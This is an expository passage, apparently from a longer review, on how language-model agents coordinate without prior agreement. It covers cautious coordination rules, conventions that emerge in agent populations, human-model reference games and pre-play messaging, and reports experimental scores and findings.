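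This success required no agreement, however, because the rule is good advice for each player even if the other doesn't follow it. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and the pair earns 5, even if Bob has never read the rule. If only Bob follows the rule, he bails out for 0.5 when he sees a light, which is slightly better than guessing at a code he doesn't know.

Worked examples were less dependable than the rule. When Hayler and colleagues replaced the rule with descriptions of good play in three other games, pairs of different models averaged about 4.8, only slightly below 5, but individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7. Some Alices evidently still used the light, and some Bobs still misread it.

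Programs were also less reliable than models choosing one move at a time. With the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast's six programs averaged 6.67 when each played both roles, which is what they would score if four removed the wall and two still used the light. The rule allows this variation because it includes the caveat that most strategies rely on some convention and leaves the model to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential. Models can judge differently, so an agreed rule works only to the extent that they interpret it the same way. That may require the shared prior the rule was supposed to replace.

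### What caution costs

In the ten-round game, the players can score 50 by revealing the correct lever every round, but they can do much better even if they haven't agreed on a code in advance. Suppose Alice sends a signal in the first round and Bob guesses. He is right half the time, so they score 0 on average. Both then know what the signal meant, and if Alice keeps to that meaning, they score 10 in each of the other nine rounds. Their expected total is 90, or 80 if the first guess is wrong.

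Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 scored in this region without the rule. With it, they revealed the lever in every round and never earned more than 50. The models applied the rule correctly, since the first signal belongs to a code that an equivalent one could replace, but the rule was wrong for this game. The players needed only the convention that a signal keeps its meaning after it has worked. This is the "repeat" principle that other-play could not justify in the two-round lever game.

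The rule had a similar effect in the harder version, where the game scrambles the link between Alice's buttons and Bob's signals. Scores for copies of the two models fell from about 82 and 77 points to just under 50. The score for programs by different models fell from 51.2 to 43.7. It had risen from 25.5 to 36.2 in the easier version, where clashing codes had lowered scores more.

On the bridge, the rule made failures more common but much less severe. Grok 4.1 Fast's copies scored −20 or worse in 30 per cent of games, up from 14 per cent, because each waited for the other to step on first. The roles of leader and follower were interchangeable, so neither copy took either. But the average score improved greatly, so the bridge must have stopped collapsing, because one collapse in the 50 games would have lowered the average by 20 points. Copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 10 per cent of games with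 or without the rule.

The rule did the clearest harm in symmetric Tiny Hanabi, where programs by different models had already coordinated by matching A with 1 and C with 2. With the rule, 16 per cent of their games scored nothing, up from 3 per cent, and their average score fell below the 8 points that the safe move guarantees. The programs had dropped their shared matching, but not all of them had switched to the safe move.

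Hayler and colleagues accept that the rule can lead agents to coordinate too little, but they prefer this to agents that rely on private conventions and fail badly. That preference is reasonable on the bridge but harder to defend in the ten-round game, where the players gave up about 40 points to avoid a first guess that could lose them at most 20 out of 100.

### A shorter rule found by search

Hayler and colleagues searched for a better rule automatically. GPT-5.4 proposed rules and changes to them, such as adding, removing or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a separate step revised the programs to comply with each candidate rule. At each of 20 steps, the search kept the rules under which independently written programs worked best together.

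The resulting rule is about a third as long as the hand-written one. Under it, a model should prefer actions that would be reasonable under any of several plausible interpretations the partner might have of the situation, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Following this advice is a matter of degree, whereas the hand-written rule bans a whole class of actions.

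The search used only programs, but the rule it found also helped Grok 4.1 Fast when it chose one move at a time, and helped it more than the hand-written version did. Programs by different models improved modestly. When the researchers paired programs written by the same model, they found no gain across the other models, and neither rule raised scores in small Hanabi. A search on two games is unlikely to find a rule that suits every game, and Hayler and colleagues expect a wider range of training games to help.

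### One rule or many answers

Developers can probably agree on a general rule more easily than on an answer for each game. They cannot list the games in advance, so they would have to keep negotiating new answers, whereas a rule also covers situations that nobody foresaw. A rule can also have reasons behind it. "Don't rely on a code your partner may not share" is sensible advice even to someone who has never heard of the other developers, but there is no similar reason to choose a convention such as "on means cat".

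The rules that are easiest to agree on also score the lowest. Playing cautiously in Cat and Dog earns 5 points, and only players who match on a code get the other 5. A rule for getting those points would have to pick one of two equally good codes, which is as arbitrary as picking a side of the road to drive on, and it would help only players who had the same rule. A well-founded rule gives up only a tenth of a point in the lever game, but 2 points out of 10 in Tiny Hanabi. Models that already shared an order for letters and numbers did not need to give up those 2 points.

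Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on one text. In their experiments they gave both partners the same text, so the results show the benefit of an agreement but don't test how hard it is to reach one. Companies might well adopt different cautious rules. In Cat and Dog this would do no harm, since any rule that led Alice to remove the wall would earn 5. On the bridge, the partners would clash if their rules named different leaders.

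### Names that spread through a population

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a rule from outside. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. In populations of 24 agents, all running the same language model, they repeatedly paired two at random. Each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a population, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek general agreement.

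Every population nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

The agents achieved this with simple habits. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. Two agents who only ever met each other would recover poorly from a mismatch this way, because both would usually switch. After one had played Q and the other M, the first switched to M with probability 0.951 and the second to Q with probability 0.995, so they would match only about 5 per cent of the time if they met again at once. In a population, an agent that switches will probably meet someone else next, and agents that have already succeeded keep their letter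 and draw the others towards it.

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, first posted in 2023 by Elif Akata and colleagues, found a similar weakness in pairs. GPT-4 did poorly in Battle of the Sexes, where partners want to match but prefer different options. It tended to insist on its own preferred option when its partner alternated between the two, and did better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move first. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

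### Which name wins

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, though each letter should have won equally often if the letters were interchangeable. Individual agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, so their strong prior determined the outcome before they interacted.

Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents showed no detectable preference. On their first move, Llama 3.1 agents chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, consistent with choosing at random. By their third move, the share was 56.3 per cent, because agents reacted differently to equivalent experiences. An agent that had failed twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, chose M next with probability 0.549. If the letters were interchangeable, an agent with the mirror-image history would have chosen Q with the same probability, but it did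 so with probability 0.152. Each further meeting then gave M more chances to succeed.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues extended this to three new models alongside Llama 3.1, eleven pairs of words and much larger groups. To make large groups practical to simulate, they measured how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where there was none. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

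Larger groups were more predictable in all cases. Beyond a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. Two agents were enough when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but Qwen needed around 10,000 for one pair of words. A few large Llama populations did not reach agreement.

### Basins of attraction

The effect of group size is easier to understand using a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place. For example, rain that falls on opposite sides of a mountain ridge ends up in different rivers.

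In a simplified group, the share of agents using M tends to grow when it is above 40 per cent and shrink when it is below. Everyone using M and everyone using Q are both stable, but M has the larger basin of attraction. If each agent makes its first choice by coin toss, the starting share will usually be near 50 per cent, inside M's basin. Chance puts the share below 40 per cent about 31 per cent of the time in a group of four, about 15 per cent of the time in a group of 24, and practically never in a group of 1,000. Individual agents have no initial preference in any of these groups, yet large groups almost always end up using M.

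In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe a very large group with an equation. If *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, then

d*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents that leave state *k* when they play again. The second counts those that enter it, where *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Change stops when every memory contains only one word, which gives one resting point for each word. The equation has no random element, so the starting shares determine which resting point the group reaches. In smaller simulated groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", chance still affected the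 outcome, but "African" won 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of the time as the groups grew.

Basins also determine how hard it is to overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues let populations settle on a letter, then added agents that always used the rival one. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could change a group's convention. For the models, the necessary share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. One model drifted from the weaker letter to the stronger without any added agents. Someone who controls a few agents could therefore easily replace some conventions but would have little chance of replacing others.

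Interaction solves the selection problem within a group but can create a new one between groups that run different models. When the words were "her" and "his", groups running Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies. Two large groups of Qwen agents that had never met would probably settle on the same word. But if a Qwen agent then met a GPT-4o agent, they would fail to coordinate, because each would use the word that had always worked in its own group. They might adjust after a few more meetings, but neither study tested this, because every population ran a single model.

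### Conventions between models and people

Pairs of one person and one language model have formed conventions less well than pairs of people or pairs of models. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a game with tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure, and the other had to pick it out of a grid. Each of ten figures came up five times over 50 turns. Partners swapped roles every turn and learned after each one whether they had succeeded. The model was GPT-5, and the people were students who did not know whether their partner was a person.

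| Pair | Accuracy in the first ten turns | Accuracy in the last ten turns | Words per description, first and last ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, then 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, then 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The copies of GPT-5 started badly and became nearly perfect, so they had learned from the game, as the pairs of people had, rather than relying only on identical defaults. But their conventions differed from people's. People tended to say what a figure resembled, such as an ice skater, and shortened the description once it worked. GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and positions and kept its descriptions long. Copies of GPT-5 also reused each other's words more than people did.

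When GPT-5 described figures to a person, it was no more likely to repeat its wording after a success than after a failure. In the three other combinations of describer and listener, success made repetition more likely. This difference may be why mixed pairs improved so little, since a convention depends on repeating what worked.

Jones and colleagues then tested whether style was the only obstacle. They prompted GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and it began to repeat successful descriptions. The share of its partners who took it for a person rose from 12 to 59 per cent. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but were still much less accurate than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. If so, partners who agree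 on how to talk still face the harder problem of agreeing on what their words refer to.

The study tested only one model, GPT-5. An earlier study used a similar game, in which one partner gave all the descriptions, and found that models did not form conventions even with each other. It is therefore too early to say how general the difference between people and models is. GPT-5 also played only with people and copies of itself, so the results don't show how models from different companies would play together.

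### Messages before play

Sending a message is the most direct way to avoid relying on a prior. In a matching game, "I will choose heads" is enough, and the listener has good reason to believe it because the speaker gains only by doing what she announced. In Cat and Dog, if Alice could send "on means cat" before the game began, the pair would earn 10 every time instead of the safe 5. Zero-shot coordination excludes such contact by definition, so messaging does not solve the problem in that setting.

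Even here, a small selection problem remains if both players speak at once. Suppose each proposes heads or tails at random and they try again whenever the proposals differ. Their chance of still disagreeing halves with each attempt and is about 3 per cent after five. If their first proposals differed and each then always adopted the other's last proposal, they would never agree, like the naming-game agents that both switch after a mismatch. A rule about who speaks first would prevent this, but the players would have to share that rule too.

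Messages are less useful when players can profit by misleading each other, as when a hunter promises "stag" whatever she plans to do. The small models that Lorè and colleagues tested earned more with messages, but a bias towards the letter A may explain part of the gain. A message works well for settling an arbitrary choice when both players want to match and understand the words in the same way.
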